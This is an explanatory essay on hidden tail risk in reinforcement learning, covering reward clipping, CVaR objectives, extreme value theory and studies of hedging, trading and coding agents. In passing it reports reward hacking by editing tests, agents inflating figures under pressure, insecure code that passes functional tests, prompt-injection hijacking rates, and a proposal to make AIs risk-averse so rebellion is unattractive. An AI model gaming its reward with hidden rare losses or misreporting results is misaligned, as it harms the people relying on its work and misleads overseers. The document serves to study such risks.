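Among these gambles, a pass mark favors the one with the rarest and largest loss, which is the loss a developer is least likely to see in testing. The agent would even accept a worse average to pass more often. If the pass mark is above 90, it would choose a gamble that scores 100 half the time and 0 otherwise over a sure 90, even though the gamble averages only 50.

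Clipping also makes the reward curve bend upward at the limit, which makes it convex there. The reward is flat for all losses beyond the limit and rises as losses shrink below it, so a straight line from a huge loss to a small gain passes above the bend. The gamble in the clipped backup example has outcomes on both sides of this bend.

Barron and colleagues prove that a linear contract, under which pay rises by the same amount for each extra unit of output, is best for the principal when the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability. Because the principal cannot fine the agent heavily for poor results, paying only for outstanding ones would be the cheapest way to motivate him, but that contract is convex, so he would gamble. A strictly concave contract would stop him from gambling, but it would weaken his reason to work hard because it rewards improvement least where results are already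 good. Linear pay makes him indifferent to fair gambles and unwilling to take any that lose on average.

Linear pay becomes expensive if the possible losses are large. The agent's pay has a floor, so it must start at that floor for the worst possible result and rise with output. If the floor is zero and the agent gets one cent for each dollar of output, the principal must pay him $200 for breaking even when the worst case is −$20,000, and $20,000 when it is −$2 million. As the worst case gets worse, the principal does best to ask for less and less effort.

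Standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so it resembles training a risk-neutral agent. Reward costs the developer no money, so the developer need not worry about overpaying for poor results, and the case for linear over concave rewards is weaker in training than in contracts. However, squeezing very large losses into a fixed range still shrinks the difference in reward between making a backup and skipping it.

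A linear scale is not always best even for people. In Barron and colleagues' model, somewhat convex pay is better if gambling is costly for the agent. In Palomino and Prat's *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers* (2002), a manager chooses how much risk to take, and one level of risk gives the highest average return. Under general conditions, the investor's best contract is a fixed bonus for beating a threshold. This contract leads the manager to take too much risk if moving away from the best level reduces the average return sharply, and too little if the reduction is small. But the investor knows which combinations of risk and return are possible when setting the threshold. A developer who doesn't know that an agent can skip backups cannot allow for it when setting a pass mark.

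### Keeping training stable without hiding the loss

Developers have good reason to cap rewards, because it makes training much less noisy. In the backup example, the unclipped reward for skipping has an average of −1 and a standard deviation of about 200, so it takes about 40,000 episodes for the standard error of the average to fall to 1. Clipping the loss to 100 reduces the standard deviation to about 1, but it also teaches the agent to skip the backup.

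An extreme reward can also be a mistake, such as a penalty of 20,000 given to good work because of a software fault. Li and colleagues show that when one reward in a group is extreme, dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the differences between the other attempts toward zero, so the algorithm learns little from them. Noise is one reason developers like simple checks. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that its developers used automatic correctness tests to avoid training a separate reward model, whose noise could dominate the updates.

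Large updates can ruin a training run too. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a model trained without a limit on changes to output probabilities. Its accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then dropped sharply around step 150 as the updates exploded.

Several methods cap the reward less tightly while keeping some of these benefits. The simplest subtracts the group's average but doesn't divide by its standard deviation. In the earlier example with 16 attempts, skipping backups then earns a total of +4 in a group without a disaster and about −10,000 in a group with one. The sum over 1,250 groups is about −5,000, so training correctly discourages skipping.

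At least two recent training projects, described in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) and *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026), have dropped the division. But the second uses a pass-or-fail reward as its baseline, and dropping the division cannot restore a loss that the score never recorded.

Developers can sometimes fix the optimizer instead of shrinking the reward. In *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), adding a constant to every reward badly disrupted training, though it should not change which policy is best. The algorithm updated the policy and a prediction of future reward under a single limit on the combined size of the updates. When prediction errors were large, they took up most of that limit, and the policy could barely learn. The researchers switched to separate networks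 for the policy and the prediction, each with its own limit, and adjusted some other settings.

*SAW* (2026) describes another approach, called GDPO, which normalizes each kind of reward separately before adding them up. If lost data had its own reward, a large weight on that reward would no longer cancel out within the group. The weight would have to be about 5,000 to outweigh the time saved in the 16-attempt example. But GDPO then normalizes the combined result across the batch, which brings back a limit, though a looser one.

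A developer who can cause the disaster on purpose can also make it smaller but more frequent in training. A loss of 100 in one episode out of 50 averages the same as a loss of 20,000 in one out of 10,000. With data loss 200 times as common, skipping backups again averages −1, even with the loss clipped to 100. The standard error of that average falls to 1 after about 200 episodes instead of 40,000. The method still fails with GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, because about 85% of groups would contain no disaster and would favor skipping by +8, against about −2 in the rest. It also works only for disasters the developer has thought of.

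## What trained agents have been seen to do

A loss counts as hidden tail risk only if it is rare and large and the agent's reward omits or undercounts it. Most familiar cases of reward hacking, such as editing a program's tests, do not qualify because the fault is easy to find. The closest cases so far come from agents that hedge options and agents that write code.

### Hedging agents that speculate

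A bank that has sold a call option loses money if the share index rises, so it usually buys some shares to offset the loss. The standard method, delta hedging, is to hold a number of shares equal to the option's delta, which is the amount the option's value changes when the index moves by one dollar. The bank adjusts its holding as the delta changes. Deep hedging replaces this rule with a neural network trained on many market histories to choose the number of shares that scores best on a given measure of risk.

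If the simulated index tends to rise, an agent can improve that score by holding extra shares, without hedging any better. Buehler, Murray and Pakkanen (2021), in *Deep Hedging*, describe hedges "polluted" by trading for profit. To prevent this, they remove the average gains from the simulated market before training. A companion paper with the same main title, *Deep Hedging* (2021), also describes the trained strategy as a mixture of true hedging and trading for profit.

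In *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) measured how large the speculative part can become. Each agent had sold a call for 3.16 with 63 trading days to run, when the index and the strike were both 100. The agents trained on 400,000 histories from a simulator fitted to S&P 500 returns. Each minimized its CVaR, which is the average loss in a stated worst fraction of cases. Only bad outcomes count if that fraction is 5%, but at 99% CVaR is close to an ordinary average, so gains can make up for losses.

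| Cases the objective counts | Average profit from departing from delta hedging | Rank correlation with delta hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 99% | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| Worst 80% | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| Worst 50% | 1.37 | −0.27 |
| Worst 15% | −0.04 | 0.94 |
| Worst 5% | −0.37 | 0.97 |

The agents whose objective counted at least half of all cases largely abandoned the hedge. Departing from delta hedging earned them high average profits but carried a small chance of extreme losses.

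The figures suggest that these agents had learned Lo's trade, selling puts. They could borrow up to 100, enough to buy about one share, and their average profits were almost identical, as you would expect if every agent bought as much as it could. Like the seller of a put, a bank that owes this call and holds one share bought with borrowed money keeps roughly the 3.16 if the index ends above 100, and loses a dollar for each dollar the index ends below 100.

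The simulated histories included these losses, even the disastrous ones, so the reward reflected them. With a strike at the current index level, moderate losses were fairly common. The agents took the trade because their objective let gains outweigh losses. The result is still good evidence that a learning agent can discover tail selling without anyone suggesting it.

François and colleagues also doubt that removing formal arbitrage from the simulator is always enough. They define a statistical arbitrage as a strategy that needs no initial money and is less risky than doing nothing under the risk measure. The strategy of the agent that counted the worst half of cases narrowly failed to meet that definition, but the agent still speculated. However, *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) ran a similar check on agents that hedge with options and found no sign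 of speculation.

Agents can also learn a habit that usually helps in real markets. In *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, Zernikov (2026) trained agents on real S&P 500 options. The agents owned a call and bet against the index to protect it. The reward penalized each day's losses and ignored its gains. In every test year from 2015 to 2023, agents trained only on earlier years bet less against the index, on average, than the standard rule required. Betting less usually helps because the volatility implied by option prices tends to rise when the index falls, which supports the call's value.

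In 2022 the index fell 19.9%, and volatility did little to hold up the call's value. The index and the call both lost value on more than half the days. On those days the agent's hedge recovered 92% of the call's loss, while the standard hedge recovered about 101%. It was the only year in which the agent's reward was significantly worse than the standard hedge's, but its average result in the worst 5% of episodes was no worse. The losses were small and spread over many days, which points to a hedging habit that stopped working rather than a hidden tail risk.

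### A market maker trained on real crashes

An agent trained on real history might behave differently from one trained in a simulator that leaves out disasters. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, using agents that run an options trading desk. A market maker buys options from clients and sells options to them, then hedges the remaining risk.

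Each episode lasts 40 trading days. The desk starts with three options, and new ones arrive at random, more often after large market moves. Every day the agent sees the index level and the combined delta of its options, and chooses how much of that delta to hedge, from −0.2 to 2 times the standard amount. Its reward is the day's change in the value of the options and the hedge, minus trading costs of 0.03%. All agents in the main comparison were trained to improve their average result in the worst 5% of cases.

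Chen and colleagues trained four agents and tested them on real data from January 2018 to August 2023. The first trained on replays of the S&P 500 from 1996 to 2017, including the dot-com crash and the 2008 financial crisis, with actual option prices. The second used the same index history but took its option values from a standard formula that assumes constant volatility. The other two trained in simulators, one with changing volatility and one with constant volatility. The table gives averages over three training runs. A negative net delta means that the desk gains if the index falls.

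| Training market | Average loss in the worst 5% of episodes, compared with delta hedging | Average net delta |
|---|---|---|
| Real index, real option prices | 3.3% smaller | −6.1 |
| Real index, formula option prices | 1.9% smaller | −2.8 |
| Simulator with changing volatility | 1.1% smaller | −4.3 |
| Simulator with constant volatility | 1.0% larger | +0.5 |

Over all five runs of the first agent, the reduction in tail loss was 3.1%, from 80.2 points to 77.7, and came mainly from falling markets. In volatile declines the agent's tail loss was 8.9% smaller than delta hedging's, but in rising markets it was 7% to 10% larger. The agent also gave up an average of 0.65 points of profit per episode, so it was in effect buying crash insurance, the opposite of what Lo's fund did. The best of six simple rules tuned on the training years achieved about half the improvement.

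The test's main weakness is that it covers only one stretch of history. The 40-day test windows overlap, so they are not independent trials. Treating each of the 1,386 start dates as a separate cluster gives a 95% interval for the improvement of 1.1 to 3.8 points, but grouping the dates into blocks of 63 trading days widens it to −2.1 to 8.1, which includes zero. All five training runs improved on delta hedging, but they faced the same crashes in the same order. An earlier comparison by Mikkilä and Kanniainen, also on the S&P 500, lends some support. *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that it too favored an agent trained on real data.

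The agent trained in the constant-volatility simulator is the most informative about hidden tail risk. Its objective also focused on the worst 5% of cases, but it didn't learn to protect against crashes, presumably because its training market had none. Even when the simulator used the actual volatility of the test years, the agent only matched delta hedging. It didn't start selling tail risk, but it had little reason to. The simulated index had no upward drift and the agent could trade only shares, so it earned no premium for bearing crash risk.

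### Agents that trade for profit

An agent that sells options is a more direct test, but only if it can choose not to sell them. In Wang, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026), *MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios*, a fixed rule sells pairs of calls and puts on the S&P 500, and the agent decides only when to close each position. The best agents returned 37.5% on average from 2024 to 2026, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.70, a measure that makes option selling look better than it is. Selling tail risk was part of the design, so the result cannot show whether an agent would choose to do it.

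Language models that could choose their own trades did the reverse. In *LiveOption*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) had eight models trade options on 2025 market data. In one task the models bet on companies' earnings announcements, and in another they traded options that expired the same day. The median return was negative for every model in both tasks. About 1,570 episodes produced 38 extreme gains and five extreme losses. The models also lost money as time passed, as buyers of options do, so they were mostly paying for a small chance of a large win.

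That is evidence about how these models trade when prompted, and they might trade differently if developers trained them on their trading profits. The test system also checked every order against margin requirements and position limits, which may have blocked some of the riskiest sales.

High profits alone are not evidence of tail selling. *Inside the Trading Loop* (2026) describes a simulated trading account that gained 34.5% in under six months, compared with 14.4% for a fund tracking the S&P 500. But at one point the account was down 26.8% from its peak, so its risk was visible. Fixed rules, rather than a language model, directed its trades.

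### Online shops with thin reserves

Businesses can take on a similar risk by keeping too little cash. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 18 language models run a simulated online shop for a year, five times each. A model starts with ¥100,000, negotiates with suppliers, sets prices and tries to finish with as much money as possible. Money from sales takes at least nine days to clear, so a shop that spends heavily on stock can run out of cash even when sales are good. If its account is overdrawn for ten mornings in a row, the shop goes bankrupt.

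Ten of the 90 runs ended in bankruptcy. Two of these were by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which failed on day 17, before any sales revenue had cleared. Even with both failures included, GPT-5.5 had the third-highest average result. The two models that earned most, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, kept the smallest average cash reserves of the 14 models that never went bankrupt. Three models that always kept more than ¥15,000 in the bank finished sixth, tenth and eleventh.

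This looks like selling tail risk, which means earning higher profits in most years in exchange for occasional ruin. The top two models had no bankruptcies, but that is weak evidence of safety, because five runs without a bankruptcy are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. All the runs also used the same calendar of promotions, natural disasters and supply problems, so more runs would not show how a shop with little cash would cope with a shock that was not on the calendar.

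But bankruptcies occurred in 11% of runs and the score counted them, so the risk was not hidden in the sense that matters here. Fan and colleagues also tested finished models and did not train them on the score, so optimizing it cannot have caused the thin reserves.

*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents running a simulated coffee supply chain for misconduct, including whether they inflate their figures under pressure to meet targets. Inflating figures would be ordinary misreporting rather than hidden tail risk, because the figures would already be false when reported and an audit could catch them before any disaster.

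### Code that passes its tests

Insecure code is a better match for hidden tail risk. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 programming tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. The instructions describe what the code should do but don't mention security. One set of hidden tests checks whether the code works, and another runs a known attack against it. For example, a program that imports documents may handle ordinary archives correctly but let a specially crafted one write files outside its own folder.

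Six leading coding agents produced working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 had the highest rate of code that was both working and secure, at only 25.1%. About two-thirds or more of each agent's working solutions therefore failed the security tests. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) had a similar result with different tasks, finding exploitable vulnerabilities in over 70% of the working code that agents wrote.

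A flaw like this may cause no harm for years, because ordinary users have no reason to send a crafted archive. But an attacker who finds it can use it against every copy of the program. If the developer trained the agent on functional tests alone, vulnerable code would earn the same reward as secure code, so the reward would not reflect the risk of a rare but large loss.

The high failure rates do not apply to programming in general, because Wu and colleagues chose tasks in which human programmers had already made a serious mistake. For most tasks, they also favored vulnerabilities that were complicated to fix. They measured whether an attack works, but not how often anyone would try it or how much damage it would do.

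It is less clear that training on outcomes causes the flaws. Selling tail risk brings a gain, but leaving out a security check may not benefit the agent at all. If agents left out checks to save effort, those that worked longer should write safer code, but Wu and colleagues found that extra steps did not make the code more secure. Agents may instead pick up bad habits from the code around them. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) studies how insecure code already in a project affects what an agent adds.

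The same paper finds that models' growing skill at finding, exploiting and repairing vulnerabilities is unrelated to how secure their own code is. Ignorance therefore doesn't fully explain the insecure code either, since a model may be able to recognize a flaw and still write it when nobody has asked about security. *DualGauge* (2025) reports that coding agents given no tests wrote their own and submitted their code once it passed. An agent that works this way will miss any attack it didn't think to test. None of these studies compared a model's code before and after outcome-based training, so they can't show that the reward is to blame.

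### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers do not appear to have run a controlled experiment in which they set the rewards for skill and for tail selling, and a learning agent chooses between getting better at its task and earning more by accepting a rare, large loss. The nearest work is on moral hazard, the problem that an agent may slack off when the principal cannot see its effort. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tests whether language models will pay for information that mainly benefits a teammate, and describes earlier experiments in which models responded to the terms of a contract. These experiments vary effort but not tail risk.

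A simulated consumer lender would be a good setting for this experiment. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), language models already manage one for 132 months, through booms and recessions. The agent could learn to pick better borrowers, or it could lend at high interest to people who will all default together in a severe recession.

Suppose a lending agent has time in each episode either to pick borrowers well or to make risky loans. Picking borrowers well adds 1 point. Risky lending adds a premium that the researchers choose, but in one episode out of 1,000 the risky lender loses 2,000 points in a severe recession. That is an average loss of 2 points per episode, so risky lending is better than picking borrowers well only if the premium is above 3 points. The researchers would try different premiums in separate training runs to see at what premium the agents switch to risky lending.

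| Severe recessions in training | Premium above which risky lending earns more reward |
|---|---|
| Occur at the true rate, and the reward counts the full loss | 3 |
| Occur at the true rate, but the reward counts at most 500 points of loss | 1.5 |
| Never occur | 1 |

If the agents switched close to these values, their behavior would depend on the recorded reward and not on the true risk. A language model might keep choosing the careful option at higher premiums. If it did so at a premium of 2, even though it had never seen a recession in training, it would have learned some caution before that training, perhaps from reading about banking crises.

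Some agents should start out able to judge borrowers, and others should have to learn. Risky lending pays from the first episode, while judging borrowers takes practice, so an unskilled agent might settle on risky lending even at a premium below 1 and never learn to judge borrowers. The researchers would also need many runs at each premium, because an agent that lends riskily for 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of never encountering a severe recession. For the same reason, they should measure risk from the agent's loans, not its profits.

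A recession should also not end the episode, because if bankruptcy were final, the researchers could not tell whether the agent was responding to the premium or to the threat of ruin. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) shows mathematically that the possibility of permanent ruin can make a reward-maximizing agent cautious or desperate, even if its reward has no special penalty for losses.

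A simpler experiment would work for code. Researchers could train two copies of the same model, rewarding the first for passing functional tests and the second for passing both functional and security tests. *SecureVibeBench* (2025) already has a separate category for code that is correct but vulnerable. If the share of such code rose during training in the first copy's output but not in the second's, the reward would be the likely cause.

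## Objectives that weigh the worst outcomes

Standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, so a disaster counts only in proportion to its probability. A developer who wants disasters to count for more can train the agent on an objective that gives bad outcomes extra weight. The usual choice is CVaR, the average result in a stated worst fraction of cases.

### What CVaR measures

Let *q*(β) be the β-quantile of the reward, the value below which a fraction β of episodes fall. For a worst fraction α,

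CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫ *q*(β) dβ, with β running from 0 to α

In the backup example, an agent that skips backups typically earns an extra reward of 1 in 9,999 of 10,000 episodes and ends the other at −19,999. The worst 1% of these are 100 episodes with an average of (99 − 19,999)/100 = −199. An agent that always makes backups gets 0. Backups therefore score 199 points higher under CVaR, but only 1 point higher under the ordinary average.

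More generally, suppose a shortcut gains *g* and loses *L* with a probability *p* that is smaller than α. Then

CVaR(α) = *g* − *pL*/α

CVaR at the 1% level multiplies the expected loss, *pL*, by 100, which partly offsets the effect of clipping. To discourage skipping backups, the clipping limit must be above 10,000 with an average-reward objective, but only above 100 with a 1% CVaR objective.

The extra weight also rules out some risks worth taking. If losing a database meant a loss of only 5,000, skipping backups would gain 0.5 per episode on average, but its CVaR would be −49. Avoiding this risk may suit a company that could not survive losing a database, but not a company with thousands of unimportant databases.

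CVaR also magnifies mistakes in the reward. In the earlier pass-fail example, the careful agent missed the time limit in 1% of jobs and the agent that skipped backups failed in 0.01%, so their average rewards differed by only about 0.01. But the careful agent's worst 1% of jobs are all failures, so its CVaR at that level is 0, while the other agent's is 0.99.

### Learning from the worst episodes

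A policy gradient is the direction in which to change a policy's parameters to raise its objective fastest. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, set out the usual way to estimate one for CVaR:

1. Run *N* episodes and add up the reward *R*ᵢ in each.
2. Find the cutoff *q̂*, the reward below which the worst fraction α of these episodes fall.
3. Discard every episode above the cutoff.
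4. Make the actions in each remaining episode less likely, in proportion to how far its reward fell below the cutoff.

As a formula, with the sum running over the episodes at or below the cutoff,

∇CVaR ≈ (1/α*N*) Σ (*R*ᵢ − *q̂*) ∇ log π(*i*)

where π(*i*) is the probability that the policy gives to the actions in episode *i*. Only the worst episodes contribute because CVaR is their average. Making a good episode slightly better would not change it.

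Suppose the database agent makes backups in half of 10,000 jobs, and α is 1%. Skipping the backup earns 1 and making it normally earns 0, but in 60 of the jobs with backups the server is busy and the reward is −10. If no data is lost, the worst 100 jobs are those 60 plus 40 other jobs with backups, and the cutoff is 0. The 60 busy-server jobs push the agent away from making backups, with a total weight of 6. If one job destroys the data, that job alone pushes the agent away from skipping backups, with a weight of about 200.

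About 39% of batches this size would contain a disaster, so training over many batches would correctly favor backups. But if the training environment has no disasters, its worst outcomes are slow backups, and an objective meant to make the agent cautious trains it to skip backups.

If no server is ever busy, the worst 100 jobs all score 0 and the agent learns nothing from the batch. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyzes this problem, which it calls "blindness to success". When too many bad episodes end with the same reward, the policy can get stuck, because the training algorithm never uses the episodes that went well.

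Several methods waste less data. *Return Capping* (2025) keeps every episode but lowers any reward above the cutoff to the cutoff. Unlike clipping losses, this limits the good results and leaves disasters at full size. Luo and Delage add a second term to the objective so that the agent learns from all the episodes. Another option, as with clipped rewards, is to run known dangerous scenarios more often.

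Developers can also apply CVaR to language models. Liu, Wu and colleagues (*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, 2026) trained models to improve the lowest-scoring fraction of their replies to each prompt. Their model takes the fraction as an input, so a user can ask for more or less caution without retraining. They compared it with models trained for one fixed fraction, using a very small language model for the experiments. An automatic scorer rated replies for harmfulness, with higher scores for safer replies.

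| Training objective | Average score in the worst 20% of replies | Average score in the worst 80% of replies |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 90% of replies | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Worst 10% of replies | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Adjustable fraction | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Focusing on the worst replies clearly improved them without lowering the broader average. But the smallest fraction used in training was one reply in ten, which is far larger than one in 10,000. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that automatic scorers are imperfect substitutes for human judgment. A harmful reply that scores well will not be among the worst 10%, so this training will not remove it.

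### Learning the whole spread of returns

Many reinforcement learning algorithms estimate the average future reward, or return, after each action. Distributional reinforcement learning estimates the full range of possible returns and their probabilities. After an action, the agent takes the immediate reward, adds the discounted range of returns it predicts from the next situation, and adjusts its earlier prediction to match. With this estimate, an agent can choose actions by CVaR instead of the average.

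Algorithms often store the range of returns as a list of quantiles. To learn the 1% quantile, the algorithm penalizes each point of error 99 times as heavily when the return is below the estimate as when it is above. The estimate then settles at the value that 1% of returns fall below.

An agent that represents its returns by a fixed set of quantiles can miss a rare disaster completely, even with unlimited data. Suppose it stores 100 evenly spaced quantiles, from 0.5% to 99.5%. Skipping the backup carries a 0.01% chance of disaster, which is too small to affect even the lowest quantile, so all 100 quantiles are +1. Their average is also +1, although the true average is −1.

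Adding quantiles further out does not solve the problem when data is limited. Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory*, point out that the variance of a quantile estimate is roughly

τ(1 − τ)/(*N f*²)

where τ is the quantile's level, *N* the number of samples and *f* the probability density at that quantile. In a long, thin tail *f* is tiny, so the estimate is very imprecise. Their solution is to learn the ordinary part of the range from data and replace the extreme part with a fitted curve.

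### Estimating losses larger than any seen so far

The curve comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Its peaks-over-threshold method uses moderately large losses to estimate very large ones. Let *X* be the loss in an episode and *u* a high threshold. For a wide class of distributions, the excess *X* − *u* among losses above *u* approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution once *u* is high enough:

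P(excess ≤ *y*) = 1 − (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excesses. The shape ξ determines how quickly large excesses become rare, and a higher ξ means a thicker tail. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes an exponential distribution, and at ξ = 1 or more the average loss is infinite.

Once the developer has estimates of ξ and σ, the average loss in the worst fraction α is approximately

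CVaR(α) ≈ *u* + σ/(1 − ξ) · [1 + (*s*^ξ − 1)/ξ], with *s* = P(*X* > *u*)/α

Suppose 100 of a database agent's 2,000 jobs run more than 10 minutes late. Their delay beyond the first 10 minutes has a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 12.9 minutes. Matching these two figures gives ξ = 0.2 and σ = 8. For the worst 0.1% of jobs, *s* is 0.05/0.001 = 50, and the formula gives an average delay of 79 minutes. Only two of the 2,000 jobs are in the worst 0.1%, so averaging them directly would be much less reliable.

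The answer depends heavily on the shape parameter, ξ. With the same average excess, it is 59 minutes when ξ is 0 and 115 minutes when ξ is 0.4. The threshold also matters, because the Pareto formula may not fit if the threshold is too low, and few losses remain to estimate ξ if it is too high.

Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) built this estimate into a training algorithm in *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*. At each update, the algorithm runs a batch of episodes, chooses a threshold using a series of statistical tests, fits the tail and calculates CVaR. It then changes each policy parameter slightly, one at a time, and repeats the calculation to see whether CVaR improves.

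The first test used simulated losses that followed a Pareto distribution exactly, which is the most favorable case for the new algorithm. The objective was the average loss over the worst 0.2% of 2,000 episodes, so the standard method had only four losses to average. The new algorithm found the best policy faster, and its advantage grew as the tail got thicker. In the second test, the agent had sold an option and had to decide how much expensive protection to buy against large price moves. The new algorithm made much smaller errors than the standard method, especially with only 1,000 simulated price paths per update, but neither settled on exactly the right amount.

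Nudging parameters one at a time is practical for a policy with one parameter but not for a neural network with thousands. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) instead calculated the effect of all the parameters at once. They trained two neural networks to hedge a call that the agent had sold, with the share price at 100 and the strike at 140. The simulated price occasionally jumped, usually upward and by a large amount. Both networks minimized the average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases, but only one used the fitted tail. The table gives their hedging errors on new price paths.

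| | Standard CVaR | Fitted tail |
|---|---|---|
| All paths: average error | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| All paths: largest error | 50.09 | 48.80 |
| Extreme paths: average error | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Extreme paths: 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Extreme paths: largest error | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The extreme paths were those with the highest 0.1% of option payouts. The fitted tail also did better on them when the researchers cut the training paths from 400,000 to 50,000.

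That is a large improvement where it matters, but it does not show that the agent's overall tail risk fell by as much. The two methods ended training with about the same CVaR. An agent can lose less on the paths with the highest payouts and still lose just as much on others.

### When the disaster has a different cause

The hedging experiment suits extrapolation because the training data already contained price jumps, which cause the worst losses. The simulated price jumped about once every ten years, so roughly 2.5% of the three-month paths included a jump. Even the smallest training set had more than 1,200 such paths, so the algorithm only had to extrapolate from moderate jumps to large ones.

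The database agent's disaster is unrelated to its delays. Suppose one job in 10,000 destroys data worth 10,000 minutes of work, and none of the 2,000 jobs in the record did so. The curve fitted to the delays predicts an average loss of 143 minutes in the worst 0.01% of jobs, about a seventieth of the true figure. Pérez Mendoza and Godin fit the curve by matching the mean and variance of the excesses, which works only if ξ is below 0.5. Even at ξ = 0.5, the prediction would be only 447 minutes.

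The theorem behind the method is still correct, because it describes what happens as the threshold rises. Here the threshold would have to rise above every ordinary delay, leaving only lost databases to fit, and the record contains none. Pérez Mendoza and Godin prove that their estimate converges to the true CVaR if all losses above the threshold follow a single Pareto distribution, but they warn that passing a statistical test does not prove that the losses do. If the sample contains only delays, a good fit gives no information about lost databases.

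Foster and Young's mimic leaves even less to work with, because the fund has no moderate losses to which anyone could fit a curve.

### Moving the loss past the cutoff

Banks have long used value at risk, a quantile of the losses. A 1% value-at-risk limit ignores any disaster with a probability below 1%, however large it is. CVaR, which averages all losses beyond the quantile, was partly an answer to this problem. The next table compares four shortcuts that each gain 1 per episode and have an expected loss of 2.

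| Chance of disaster | Loss | 1% quantile | True CVaR at 1% | Chance that 10,000 episodes show no disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | −99 | −99 | Almost zero |
| 0.5% | 400 | +1 | −199 | Almost zero |
| 0.01% | 20,000 | +1 | −199 | 37% |
| 0.0001% | 2,000,000 | +1 | −199 | 99% |

An agent judged by the quantile can avoid the penalty by making the disaster rarer than 1%. The true CVaR still counts a disaster that rare, but training uses an estimate. For the last shortcut, a run of 10,000 episodes will almost certainly contain no disaster, so the estimated CVaR will be +1, as if the shortcut carried no risk. As before, the agent doesn't have to plan this.

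Even a limit on the true CVaR can fail to restrain an agent that does not bear the losses. Armstrong and Brigo (2019), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, consider a trader with limited liability who must keep CVaR within a limit. A trade might end at +1 in 9,999 cases out of 10,000 and at −99 in the other. Its worst 1% of outcomes average exactly zero, so it uses up none of the limit. If the trader makes the trade a thousand times larger, the possible loss grows to 99,000 but the CVaR is still zero.

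Armstrong and Brigo prove that, in markets where traders can scale up any trade at the same price, a CVaR limit fails to restrain such a trader exactly when a trade of this kind exists. At the 1% level, this requires someone willing to pay about 100 times the expected loss to insure against some event. Such events always exist in the standard textbook model of option prices. For real S&P 500 options, the result depended on how they estimated the probabilities, but under some realistic estimates the limit failed even when CVaR covered only a very small fraction of outcomes at the worst end.

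The weakness is that CVaR grows only in proportion to the size of the trade. A limit on the average squared loss would work better. In the example, doubling the trade roughly quadruples that average, from 0.98 to 3.9, so the trader soon reaches any limit. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (2020) finds that a CVaR limit can also work if the bank applies it continuously rather than only at the start. Either way, the bank needs a reasonable estimate of the disaster's probability. This weakness matters mainly for agents that control money or other resources, because a database agent cannot scale up a skipped backup as a trader can scale up a position.

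### Tail limits on language-model agents

A developer can also limit tail risk while an agent is working. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, give a language-model agent a risk budget of 20 points for a whole task. Before each step, their system samples 200 versions of what the agent might output and scores the risk of each. It then averages roughly the worst 5%, with the most weight on the highest scores. If the result exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the step and tries another action. After several failures, it ends the task with a safe reply.

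The main tests measured how often attackers could hijack the agent with malicious instructions. Averaged over four models, the success rate of instructions inserted directly into the prompt fell from 77% to 45%. The focus on the tail mattered, since with GPT-5.2 the rate was 48% under the full system but 78% when Pan and colleagues replaced the tail measure with an ordinary average. The system used 2.3 times as much computation as an undefended agent. On a separate benchmark, it missed 4% of risky cases but wrongly flagged 37% of harmless ones.

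These are attacks rather than hidden tail risks, which the system's scorer might not detect. Part of the score comes from rules that check the tool's name, its arguments, any personal data or passwords, and whether anything goes to an outside address. The rest comes from a language model that is given much the same information, along with the task so far.

The published rules score only tool calls, so they do not penalize an agent for skipping a backup. Calling a tool named "update_table" would use about 2.6 points whether or not the agent had made a backup first. Calling a tool named "upload_backup" that sent a copy to an outside server would use about 39, nearly twice the budget for the whole task, because the rules treat uploads to outside addresses as critical. The language model might detect a missing backup or identify an upload as a sensible precaution, but Pan and colleagues did not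 test this.

Sampling more outputs would not help either, because the 200 samples differ only in what the agent might write. The one-in-10,000 chance comes from what could happen to the database afterward.

### AIs that are cautious with their own money

CVaR training makes an agent avoid bad results on its task. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes something different, which is to make AI systems risk-averse about resources of their own, such as money or computing time. The aim is to make rebellion unattractive to an AI with the wrong goals. Developers would pay the AI a small wage and train it to value additional wealth less and less, ideally according to

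*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*)

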